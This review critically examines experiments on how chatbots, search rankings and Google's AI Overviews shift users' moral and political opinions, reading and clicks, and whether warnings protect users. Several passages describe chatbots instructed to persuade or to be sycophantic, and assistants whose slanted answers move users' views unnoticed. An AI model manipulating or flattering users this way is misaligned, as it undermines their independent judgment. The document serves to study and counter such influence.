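Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether its moral advice influenced people (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They had asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, and they kept three answers of each kind.

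US residents then read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people. In the "switch" version, the participant can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the participant can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from a moral adviser.

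The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, where most people normally reject the sacrifice, it reversed the majority view. The researchers conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. This is clearly true for the switch dilemma, but in the bridge dilemma the effect was smaller when people knew the advice came from ChatGPT, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

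Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. Yet the judgments they said they would have made without it still differed depending on which advice they had read.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. As planned in advance, the researchers kept only those who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had ignored the text were likely to fail that test, so the result applies to attentive readers. The exclusion may also have made the groups less comparable. If people remember advice more easily when they agree with it, removing those who forgot it would make advice and judgment match more often in the remaining sample, even if the advice had no influence.

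The study is now mainly of historical interest. Participants read a transcript instead of asking their own questions, and the model was an early one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on these two dilemmas has since become more utilitarian, meaning more supportive of sacrificing one person to save five. Advice that consistently leans one way could have a larger total effect than the early, contradictory advice, whose effects on different users would partly cancel out.

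Later work supports the main finding but shows its limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice had a similar influence to expert advice. It did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect either. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, found that people trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

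In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett tested whether people follow such advice because its reasons convince them. In one of their three studies, a language model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People seemed to be deferring to the model more than learning from it. In the political experiments, by contrast, models that gave more information were more persuasive. This is probably because people know little about many policies but already understand the facts of an everyday moral dilemma, so a chatbot has less to teach them about the dilemma.

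### Chatbots compared with web search

People who don't ask a chatbot often search the web instead, so comparing chatbots with search is more realistic than comparing them with doing nothing. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body that tests AI systems. They also surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of the chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information about politics or current affairs.

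In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. They rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects before and after the research, so the two subjects they had not researched served as a comparison.

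Researching a topic with either tool made people's beliefs about it more accurate. On the seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among searchers, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. These changes are small, and the chatbots' apparent advantage disappears in the full analysis, which accounts for the topics people did not research. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for searchers.

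The claim that chatbots and search engines are equally good is a little too strong. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. They treat this as support for equivalence because the range contains the whole negligible zone, but the range should fit inside that zone. Researching a subject had an average effect of 0.26, so the results are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than that average to 50% more effective. The results do make it unlikely that using a chatbot left people much worse informed than searching did.

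Researching the subjects also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The cause is therefore probably the subjects, the available information or the wording of the questions. Without a search group for comparison, researchers might have attributed the shift to left-leaning chatbots.

In separate studies with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no difference from the ordinary version in how well people distinguished true statements from false ones. The persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects could cancel out in the average. The result suggests that these instructions did little damage to factual knowledge, but it is weak evidence that they failed to change opinions, so it does not clearly contradict the persuasion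 experiments.

The comparison is also becoming outdated. The chatbots in it could not search the web, but most chatbots now can, and AI summaries have made search engines more like chatbots.

### Default answers about politics

Two large experiments with more recent models tested whether ordinary political conversations change opinions, and they appear to disagree.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Opinions on the proposals moved significantly more among people who had discussed them. The effect was smaller than in experiments where researchers told models to persuade, and it was very similar across the six models.

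About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers shifted between the first and second time they were asked by an average of 0.94 points for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI chatbots. These averages overstate the chatbots' effect because they include movement in either direction, including random changes.

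All 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. The travel group showed no such pattern, so thinking about the questions again can't explain it. Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Just over half the proposals (34 of 65) were about how chatbots should behave, a subject on which few people can have had firm opinions.

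Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether users' views moved towards the political position of the model they used. They had 43 models answer survey questions on policy, and picked those with the most conservative and most liberal answers on each of four issues: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On gun control, for example, the conservative group included Grok 4.3 and the liberal group included GPT-4o.

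Each of 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each subject. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no conversation or to talk for three minutes with a model that behaved naturally, one told to argue its side, or one that presented both sides. They then supported or opposed the proposal.

According to the paper's summary, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. That figure combines models behaving naturally with models told to argue their side. Models behaving naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while telling a model to argue its side moved people 10.6 points further. We would expect an average of about 3.5 if roughly a third of the conversations were with models told to argue. A different mix would have produced a different average, so the 3.5-point figure doesn't measure the effect of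 ordinary chatbots.

The finding of no effect in natural conversations is unusually informative because the researchers decided in advance on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and the data ruled out an effect that large. The margin is roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. This estimate converts the published range of odds using the ratio between odds and percentage points in the study's other results.

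The researchers found no significant effect in their main analysis, which compared conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones, or when they compared people who talked to each group of models with people who had no conversation or a balanced one. The second comparison matters because the study's survey results suggest that nearly all models lean the same way, and the main analysis would miss a shift that they all produced.

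The two findings can both be true. Hewitt and colleagues' conversations lasted about ten minutes and dealt mostly with less familiar proposals, and the final opinion scale could register small changes. Aldahoul and colleagues allowed three minutes on some of the most familiar disputes in American politics, and asked only for support or opposition. They also tested whether opinions moved towards the model's own side. An ordinary chatbot might change opinions by explaining how a proposal works, but not necessarily towards the position it would take in a survey.

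Chatbots' answers to real users may also be less partisan than their answers to survey questions suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues put real users' political questions to five newer models and used other language models to classify the replies. These classified between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral and most of the rest as liberal-leaning. Their classifications often differed, so these shares are approximate.

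Other studies did find that models shifted users' views without being instructed to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, for example, voters shifted towards Joe Biden. A conversation comparing two candidates gives a model's bias towards one of them more chances to appear than a question about tax policy does.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read either Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers towards more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, although the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate.

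Digital Watch attributes the slant to the models' training data, but Aldahoul and colleagues' results suggest it arises at a later stage of training. In three families of models, the versions trained only to predict text were mostly near the political centre, while the versions tuned to follow instructions and please users gave answers close to those of strong Democrats.

The history experiment compares GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia's editors also chose what to include and how to word it. If the two summaries lead readers to different opinions, at least one has influenced its readers through selection or framing, but the comparison can't show which one did.

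## Do rankings and AI summaries change what people read and buy?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set people a task and then asked for their opinions. Other researchers have altered search pages during people's ordinary browsing and recorded what those people did next. In these experiments, moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks by 44%, and Google's AI Overviews cut visits to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared.

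None of these field experiments measured what people believed about the subjects they searched for. Two included surveys, but only about search itself, such as how easy it was to find information. The experiments are good evidence about attention, and a ranking or summary can change people's minds only if they notice it.

### Moving a result by one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison sites down its search results while displaying its own service in prominent boxes. The case depended partly on how much traffic such changes can redirect. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found a way to measure this without access to Google's systems.

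They recruited 85 people to install a Chrome extension. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and displayed the page that way, all in about 40 milliseconds. Some searches kept their original order. In others, the extension swapped two of the top three results, hid the shopping boxes (sometimes with the advertisements), or combined a swap with hiding both. Anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement, which made the changes harder to notice.

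Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google. The researchers analysed 45,625, after excluding clicks from each person's first four days and from pages the extension could not read reliably. The paper's introduction describes the 57,000 as search queries, but they are clicks.

In the original order, the first result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, its share fell by 19 percentage points to 24%, a 44% drop. Moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 points. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it was moved to third. On average, whichever result was at the top got the most clicks. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there.

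Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to estimate performative power, their term for the largest average change in behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing a different arrangement. An experiment can test only some arrangements, so the largest effect it finds is a lower bound, which is 27 points for the first result on Google.

The extension sent data only when somebody clicked, so these percentages are shares of clicks, not of searches, and can't show whether people gave up more often when the order was worse. The researchers had contacted the participants personally or by email, and 85 people is a small group to generalise from, however many clicks each contributes. The Commission's case file gives the result some support, since it reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places. The effect on Bing looked larger, at 26 points for a drop of one place, but that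 figure is based on only about 500 clicks.

These changes were far milder than the reversed rankings in the Kadoodle experiments. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept them mild partly because users react badly to poor results. A test on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week for that reason. A search company that wanted to slant its rankings heavily would presumably face the same problem.

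### Removing Google's AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a similar extension to test AI summaries in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, the field experiment behind the 39.8% figure reported earlier. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop Chrome and followed each for two weeks in early 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 had all their searches sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

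More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so demand effects are unlikely. The table compares those groups using the study's April 2026 draft.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside clicks per search** | | |
| Searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
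| **Searches with no outside click** | | |
| Searches that triggered an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Searches that did not | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | 60% | 50% |

Overviews reduced outside clicks by 38% on the searches that triggered them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a June revision changed the two averages to 0.37 and 0.62, raising the estimate to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups behaved almost identically. Radsch (2026) adds in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the researchers later switched the groups and saw the effect reverse.

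The effect on Google's total outgoing traffic was about half as large, because overviews appeared on roughly 42% of searches. Across all searches, outside clicks fell 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search.

Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the draft's totals show that those without overviews made an average of 7.6 more outside clicks on the affected searches than the control group, which averaged 16. The standard error of 2.03 implies a 95% range of about 3.6 to 11.5 extra clicks. Overviews therefore removed an estimated 32% of clicks, with a plausible range of about 18% to 42%. The estimate is lower than 38% because the group without overviews happened to make slightly fewer searches that would have triggered one, about 38 per person compared with 42.

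Overviews affected clicks only when they appeared at the very top of the page, as more than 80% did. In those searches, outside clicks per search were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview appeared lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google decides where an overview goes, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the ranking experiment. The first ordinary result, which had the most clicks to lose, received 0.12 clicks per search beneath an overview and 0.23 when the extension removed it.

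With or without overviews, people rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The survey supports this as a claim about perceptions, but it doesn't support the headline of Radsch's article, which says that overviews "give users nothing". People who hadn't noticed that the overviews were missing had little reason to change their ratings, and a general rating after two weeks could easily fail to reflect a few seconds saved on each search. Nobody tested whether participants had found correct answers.

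Google disputes that its AI features harm websites. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* describes overall traffic to sites as relatively stable and the remaining clicks as more valuable. Stable traffic is compatible with the experiment, since clicks per search can fall while the number of searches grows. The claim that the remaining clicks are more valuable fits less well, because according to ProMarket, people who clicked through stayed on the site about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had overviews.

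In the revised results, 73% of searches ended without a visit to any other site when there was an overview, compared with 54% when there wasn't. This share may be the most relevant figure for beliefs, because one-sided summaries can shift attitudes, and someone who never opens another page is less likely to come across the missing side. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, so roughly one search in thirteen ended on Google's page because of the overview. In those cases the person either relied on what Google displayed or gave up.

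### A second experiment on Google

Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a similar preregistered experiment with 1,100 people in August 2026. According to Lazuk's (2026) summary in *Examining New Research*, removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside click by 8.8 percentage points. The closest figure in Agarwal and Sen's draft is the 10-point difference in the table's last row. Lazuk gives no margin of error, but the two estimates are close enough that each study makes the other more credible.

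The two experiments' results differ more for AI Mode. Wang, Gleason and colleagues found that people restricted to AI Mode clicked through 18.8 percentage points less often. In the other experiment, the share of searches with a click to an outside site was 10 percentage points lower in AI Mode than in ordinary Google search.

Differences in method probably explain part of this gap. Agarwal and Sen treated each AI Mode conversation as one search, so a person who asked five questions and clicked once counted as having clicked. Many of their participants also uninstalled the extension or found ways around it during the two weeks, and those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with AI Mode. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, reports that participants in the experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues used AI Mode for one week.

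In both experiments, people disliked being restricted to AI Mode. In Agarwal and Sen's revised results, overall satisfaction was 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than in the control group, even though the unhappiest participants had probably left. Lazuk reports lower trust and satisfaction, a weaker sense of control, and an 11.2-point increase in the use of other search engines. Some participants complained of trouble reaching specific websites. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question would probably rate it more highly than people who have to use it to find a login page.

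Earlier evidence on AI Overviews was observational. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Fortune (2025) reports that people stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

Such comparisons can mislead, because Google may show summaries mostly for searches where people would not have clicked on a result anyway. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 outside clicks and those without averaged 0.63, a difference of 40%. The causal effect estimated from the experiment was 38%, so observation alone would have given nearly the right answer in this sample, although nobody could have known that without the experiment.

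Links inside the overviews replace few of the lost visits. Radsch puts clicks on these links at about 7% of outside clicks on the affected searches, or one for about every 40 searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

Some sites may still gain in other ways. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) estimates from observational data that AI Overviews increased commenting on Reddit by about 12%, and that AI Mode largely removed this increase.

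### AI answers at The Washington Post

An experiment at The Washington Post seems to point the other way. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI answers led readers to search more and encounter a wider range of topics. The newspaper ran the experiment from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before launching its AI search tool, and gave the researchers the records to analyse.

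When readers first searched the Post's site, its software assigned them to one of two groups. The control group of 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list with an AI answer above it, which cited up to five Post articles. Both groups searched the same archive. The groups' earlier behaviour showed small but statistically significant differences, which would be unlikely with perfect randomisation. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the results.

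To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics and calculated an "effective number" for each reader. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. Someone who reads the same four but devotes 70% of their reading to one, and 10% to each of the others, has about 2.6. (The calculation takes the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something spreads across categories.)

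The average was 4.58 in the control group and 5.55 among readers with AI answers, a difference of 0.97 with a 95% range of 0.86 to 1.08. The ten most popular topics made up 40.7% of what a typical reader consumed in the control group and 36.7% in the AI group. Readers also had more in common, as the share who encountered at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 36.9% to 55.4%.

These results depend heavily on what counts as reading. Lee and colleagues count every AI answer shown on screen as read, and they estimate its topics by averaging those of the articles it cited. An answer that cites five articles will often cover more topics than a single article, so some of the extra breadth comes from the method.

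When only opened articles were counted, the range of topics each person read about did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of people who opened an article on one of the widely read topics was slightly lower with AI answers, at 35.1%. The choice of articles still shifted somewhat, with the AI group leaning towards less popular topics.

The measure of individual breadth also includes only readers with at least two opened articles or displayed answers. A reader with AI answers could qualify by searching twice and opening nothing, while a control reader who did the same would be excluded. Lee and colleagues report that the result persists when they equalise how much each reader consumed, which partly addresses this problem.

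The amount of information per reader rose by 82%, but the number of opened articles rose by only 6%. More than nine tenths of the increase therefore came from AI answers that appeared on the screen, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell how fully people read or understood these. They also measured the range of topics rather than viewpoints. A reader could see answers about immigration, housing and schools that all omit the same side of each debate, and the researchers would still count this as a broader range.

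### Why the results differ

The Post and Google experiments had largely similar results for a single search. The Post's readers opened 18% fewer articles per search when an AI answer appeared above the results. The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, while the share followed by a click on an article cited in the AI answer rose by 14 points, a net fall of about 7 points.

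Even the 14 points partly reflect how the researchers classified articles. They counted an article as cited if an AI answer had already cited it in the same session, so the category would include an article that a reader opened from the ordinary list after ignoring the answer.

The main difference in behaviour was that the Post's readers searched 29% more often with AI answers, which more than made up for opening fewer articles per search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of Google searches, but their estimate was imprecise. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, with a 95% range from 22 fewer to 12 more. If overviews had also increased searches by 29%, people without them would have made about 22 fewer, which is at the edge of that range.

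There are also good reasons to expect people to behave differently on Google. The Post's AI answers were new in 2024, and curiosity may have prompted some of the extra searches. People visit a newspaper's site to read the news, so an answer about one story could easily lead to a search about another. Many Google searches have a narrower purpose, such as checking a date or an opening time, and end once the answer appears.

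The studies also measured reading differently. At the Post, a click on a cited article still brought the reader to the Post. Agarwal and Sen counted visits that left Google, because they wanted to know what publishers lose. If they had used the Post study's method and counted each displayed overview as one item read, the figures for affected searches would have been 1.38 items with overviews and 0.61 without. Overviews would then appear to more than double what people read.

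That way of counting is reasonable for measuring which subjects people come across. It is a poor measure of how closely they examine the evidence, for which the fall in articles opened per search seems more informative.

### From clicks to purchases

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that when Google displayed a shopping box, the box took 22.4% of clicks, mostly from ordinary results. Compared with a page that had neither a shopping box nor advertisements, the first ordinary result lost 23% of its clicks when the box appeared, 44% when advertisements appeared as well, and 66% when the extension also moved the result down one place. The 66% figure is rough because these searches made up only 3.2% of the data, or about 1,460 clicks spread across seven arrangements.

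In the researchers' worked example, a price-comparison site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. If the site lost 53% of its clicks in those positions because of a small rearrangement, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

A site that loses visits may not lose sales, because the people who no longer visit might never have bought anything. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) examined both visits and sales. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, Ursu used public data from the travel site Expedia, collected while the order of results was random. Ordinarily a site puts its most appealing hotels first, so a high-ranking hotel might sell well because of its quality. Randomizing the order makes position unrelated to quality.

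Ursu found that a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had examined it. Ranking still affects sales because more people examine a hotel when it is ranked higher. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people open a hotel's page when it is in first place, and 30 out of 1,000 do when it is in tenth. If one in ten of those who open the page books a room in either position, the hotel gets ten bookings in first place and three in tenth.

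The second step is less certain than the first, because people choose which hotels to examine. Someone who scrolls down to the tenth hotel and opens its page has probably seen something they like, which should make them more likely to book. If a high position also made a hotel seem better, the two effects could cancel out, and bookings among people who had opened the page would look unrelated to position.

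The same distinction applies to search results about politics or health. A ranking could change opinions by determining which pages people read, even if nobody treats a high position as a sign of quality. Hotel bookings can't show how much each process changes beliefs. Hotel shoppers usually know what price and location they want, while many participants in the Kadoodle experiments knew almost nothing about the candidates.

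There is less evidence that AI summaries in search affect purchases. Agarwal and Sen found that people clicked on advertisements at the same rate with and without overviews, about 0.02 times per search. That rate amounts to less than one click per person over two weeks on the affected searches, so the study could have missed a sizeable change. PPC Land reports that overviews also had no significant effect on outside clicks when people searched to buy or do something. These searches made up only 12% of the total, so that estimate is also imprecise. The clearest effect was on searches for information, where removing the overview added 0.26 clicks per search.

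A summary can also change how people see a product they are already considering. Alessa and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The product and the underlying review were the same, so this is an effect of framing. But the study measured stated intentions, which tend to change more than behavior.

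## Do people notice the bias, and do warnings protect them?

In most of the experiments, the majority of people gave no sign of noticing that the rankings or chatbots were slanted, although the usual test probably misses many who did. Warnings have had mixed results. Alerts on biased search results cut the shift in votes by two fifths to two thirds, and a warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot cut the change in attitudes by about half. Warning people about a biased writing assistant made no detectable difference.

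### How the studies measured noticing

After the 2015 ranking experiments, Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the search rankings had "bothered" them, and let them explain. They counted participants as aware of the bias only if they answered yes and their explanation included words that suggested bias. They say in their paper, which Epstein (2023) included in his Senate testimony, that they avoided asking directly about bias because leading questions produce false reports of it.

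Researchers asked almost the same question in two later studies. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) used pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, who were competing to become UK prime minister in 2015. Epstein and Li used their three non-election topics. The table covers people who saw a slanted ranking without any alert.

| Experiment | Disguise | Counted as aware |
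|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | None | 25% |
| San Diego 2 | Positions 4 and 27 swapped | 15% |
| San Diego 3 | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 0% |
| US online, 2015 | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 8.6% |
| UK candidates, 2017 | None | 8.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | None | 38.2% |
| Fracking | None | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | None | 28.6% |

The San Diego results suggest that a disguise can hide the slant completely, but only 68 people saw each version. When the online experiment used the third disguise on 1,400 people, 120 noticed. In the 2017 study, only 8.1% counted as aware, even though the first 15 results all favoured the same candidate and there was no disguise. Epstein and Li describe their 38.2% as consistent with earlier undisguised experiments, but it is nearly five times the 2017 figure. Something besides the disguise must explain much of the variation, perhaps the topic or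 people's willingness to complain.

The 2017 study also gives good reason to think the measure misses people who noticed the bias. Only 21.5% of the participants who saw a banner saying their results were biased towards a named candidate counted as aware. A few may have ignored the banner, but others probably read it and either had no complaint or complained in words that were not on the researchers' list. Epstein and colleagues call their measure a lower bound, so some of the 91.4% who showed no awareness in the 2015 online study may have noticed the bias.

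Researchers could control for the effect of leading questions by asking everyone, including the control group, which side the results had favoured and by how much. The question might make people think of bias, but it would do so in every group, so a difference between the groups would show that people had perceived the slant.

People seem better at noticing bias when they have something to compare. In *Differential Bias* (2022), people could tell which of two sets of arguments was more one-sided, especially after training in which red and green signals marked each argument's stance. Search engine users normally see only one ranking.

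Researchers asked participants about bias more directly in the writing studies. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, participants said whether they agreed that the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among people who probably shared the assistant's opinion, only 10% disagreed. Among people whose opinion it contradicted, 30% disagreed, but more than half agreed. The wording makes these answers hard to interpret, because someone could find every suggestion reasonable and still notice that they all argued for the same side.

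A minority of participants thought the assistant had affected them. About 34% of those who shared its opinion said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not. Dolan reports that most people in the 2026 experiments called the biased assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

### Did people who noticed the bias shift more?

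In the 2015 online study, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among the 1,280 who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that noticing the bias may strengthen its effect, because people trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as a sign that the favoured candidate is better.

The evidence for this is weak. The 95% range for VMP among people who noticed is 32.4% to 57.6%, which contains the range for everyone else (32.6% to 40.1%). These figures imply that the favoured candidates' support rose from 60 to 87 people among those who noticed, or 22.5 percentage points, and by 18.2 points among the rest, a difference of about five people. In the Indian study, VMP was 33.3% among people who noticed and 10.5% among the others, but only ten people noticed, and the published figures imply that support among them rose from three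 to four.

In the 2017 study, the gap was larger and is unlikely to be due to chance. Without an alert, VMP was 67.9% among people who noticed the bias and 36.8% among those who did not. By the same calculation, support rose by about 29 points among the 65 or so who noticed and 18 points among the rest.

Even so, participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed it also clicked more on lower-ranked results, so they may have read more and had more chances both to spot the slant and to be persuaded by it. The scoring could also have created part of the gap, because phrases such as "mostly negative" and "nothing positive" counted as awareness. A participant who complained that the articles about Cameron were mostly negative may have been persuaded by them without suspecting the ranking.

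Epstein and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that awareness reduces the effect when an alert is present. With a simple alert, VMP was 16.7% among people who counted as aware and 23.6% among the others, but with a detailed alert it was 15.9% and 13.3%. The ranges overlap in both cases. Comparing people randomly given an alert with people who weren't is a much better test of whether knowing about the bias helps.

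### Alerts on search results

The 2017 study made that comparison with 3,600 people from Mechanical Turk, mostly Americans. One third saw no alert. Another third saw a banner with a caution symbol, and the banner named the candidate their results favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. In each third, 800 people saw a slanted ranking and 400 saw one that alternated between the candidates. The table covers the people who saw slanted rankings.

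| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMP | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Net rise in percentage points | 19.1 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Switched to the favoured candidate | 182 | 120 | 102 |
| Switched away from the favoured candidate | 29 | 32 | 50 |

The banner worked almost entirely by reducing the number of people who switched to the favoured candidate. Adding the marks lowered that number a little further and raised the number who switched away. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some people were reacting against an attempt to influence them. The marks may also have helped people find results favouring the other candidate, since those who saw the marks spent more time on, and clicked more on, the 16th result, where the marks changed from one candidate to the other.

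Some of the reduction could be a demand effect. A banner saying that the results favour Cameron reveals much of the study's purpose, and some participants may have avoided choosing him to show that they had not been fooled. The alerts were also as accurate as the researchers could make them, because four people had rated every page beforehand. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would show such alerts on real searches, but it would have to rate the pages automatically.

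The paper also states that only alternating the results eliminated the effect completely. But the alternating ranking was the control condition and favoured neither candidate, so there was no slant for people to follow. Even so, of the 400 people who saw it without an alert, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net movement of 3.3 percentage points. The control group in the 2015 online study also drifted towards one candidate. Alternating the order removes the advantage of being ranked first, but the pages as a whole can still make a better case for one side.

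An equal-time rule would also be hard to apply outside two-candidate elections. Epstein and Li point out that search results are useful because they put the best information first, and that such a rule would generally make them worthless.

### Warnings about writing assistants and chatbots

In the second 2026 writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the earlier version of their paper, reports that neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

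That claim may be slightly too strong. The experiment divided 1,097 people into at least four groups, so the groups averaged at most about 275 people. Based on final answers alone, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations either way, and the margin is larger for smaller groups. Accounting for people's earlier opinions would reduce it. But if the assistant's effect was about as large as in 2023, roughly 0.2 standard deviations, a warning could have halved that effect without the study detecting the reduction.

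In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a warning did make chatbots less persuasive. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political subject, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this shift by 48%, with a 95% range of 37% to 60%.

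The true reduction could be larger or smaller. The chatbot argued against each person's initial opinion unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, so some of the 8.4 points would have occurred without the chatbot, and a warning could not have prevented that part. On the other hand, participants had stated their opinion only minutes earlier, so a warned participant who wanted to seem hard to manipulate could repeat the first answer.

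*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning on 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to talk each of them out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In a stronger version of the warning, people also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

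Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.93 points with the lighter warning and by 0.86 with the stronger one, a drop 28% smaller than without a warning. With the stronger warning, 22.1% of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 34.4% without a warning. People who read the stronger warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

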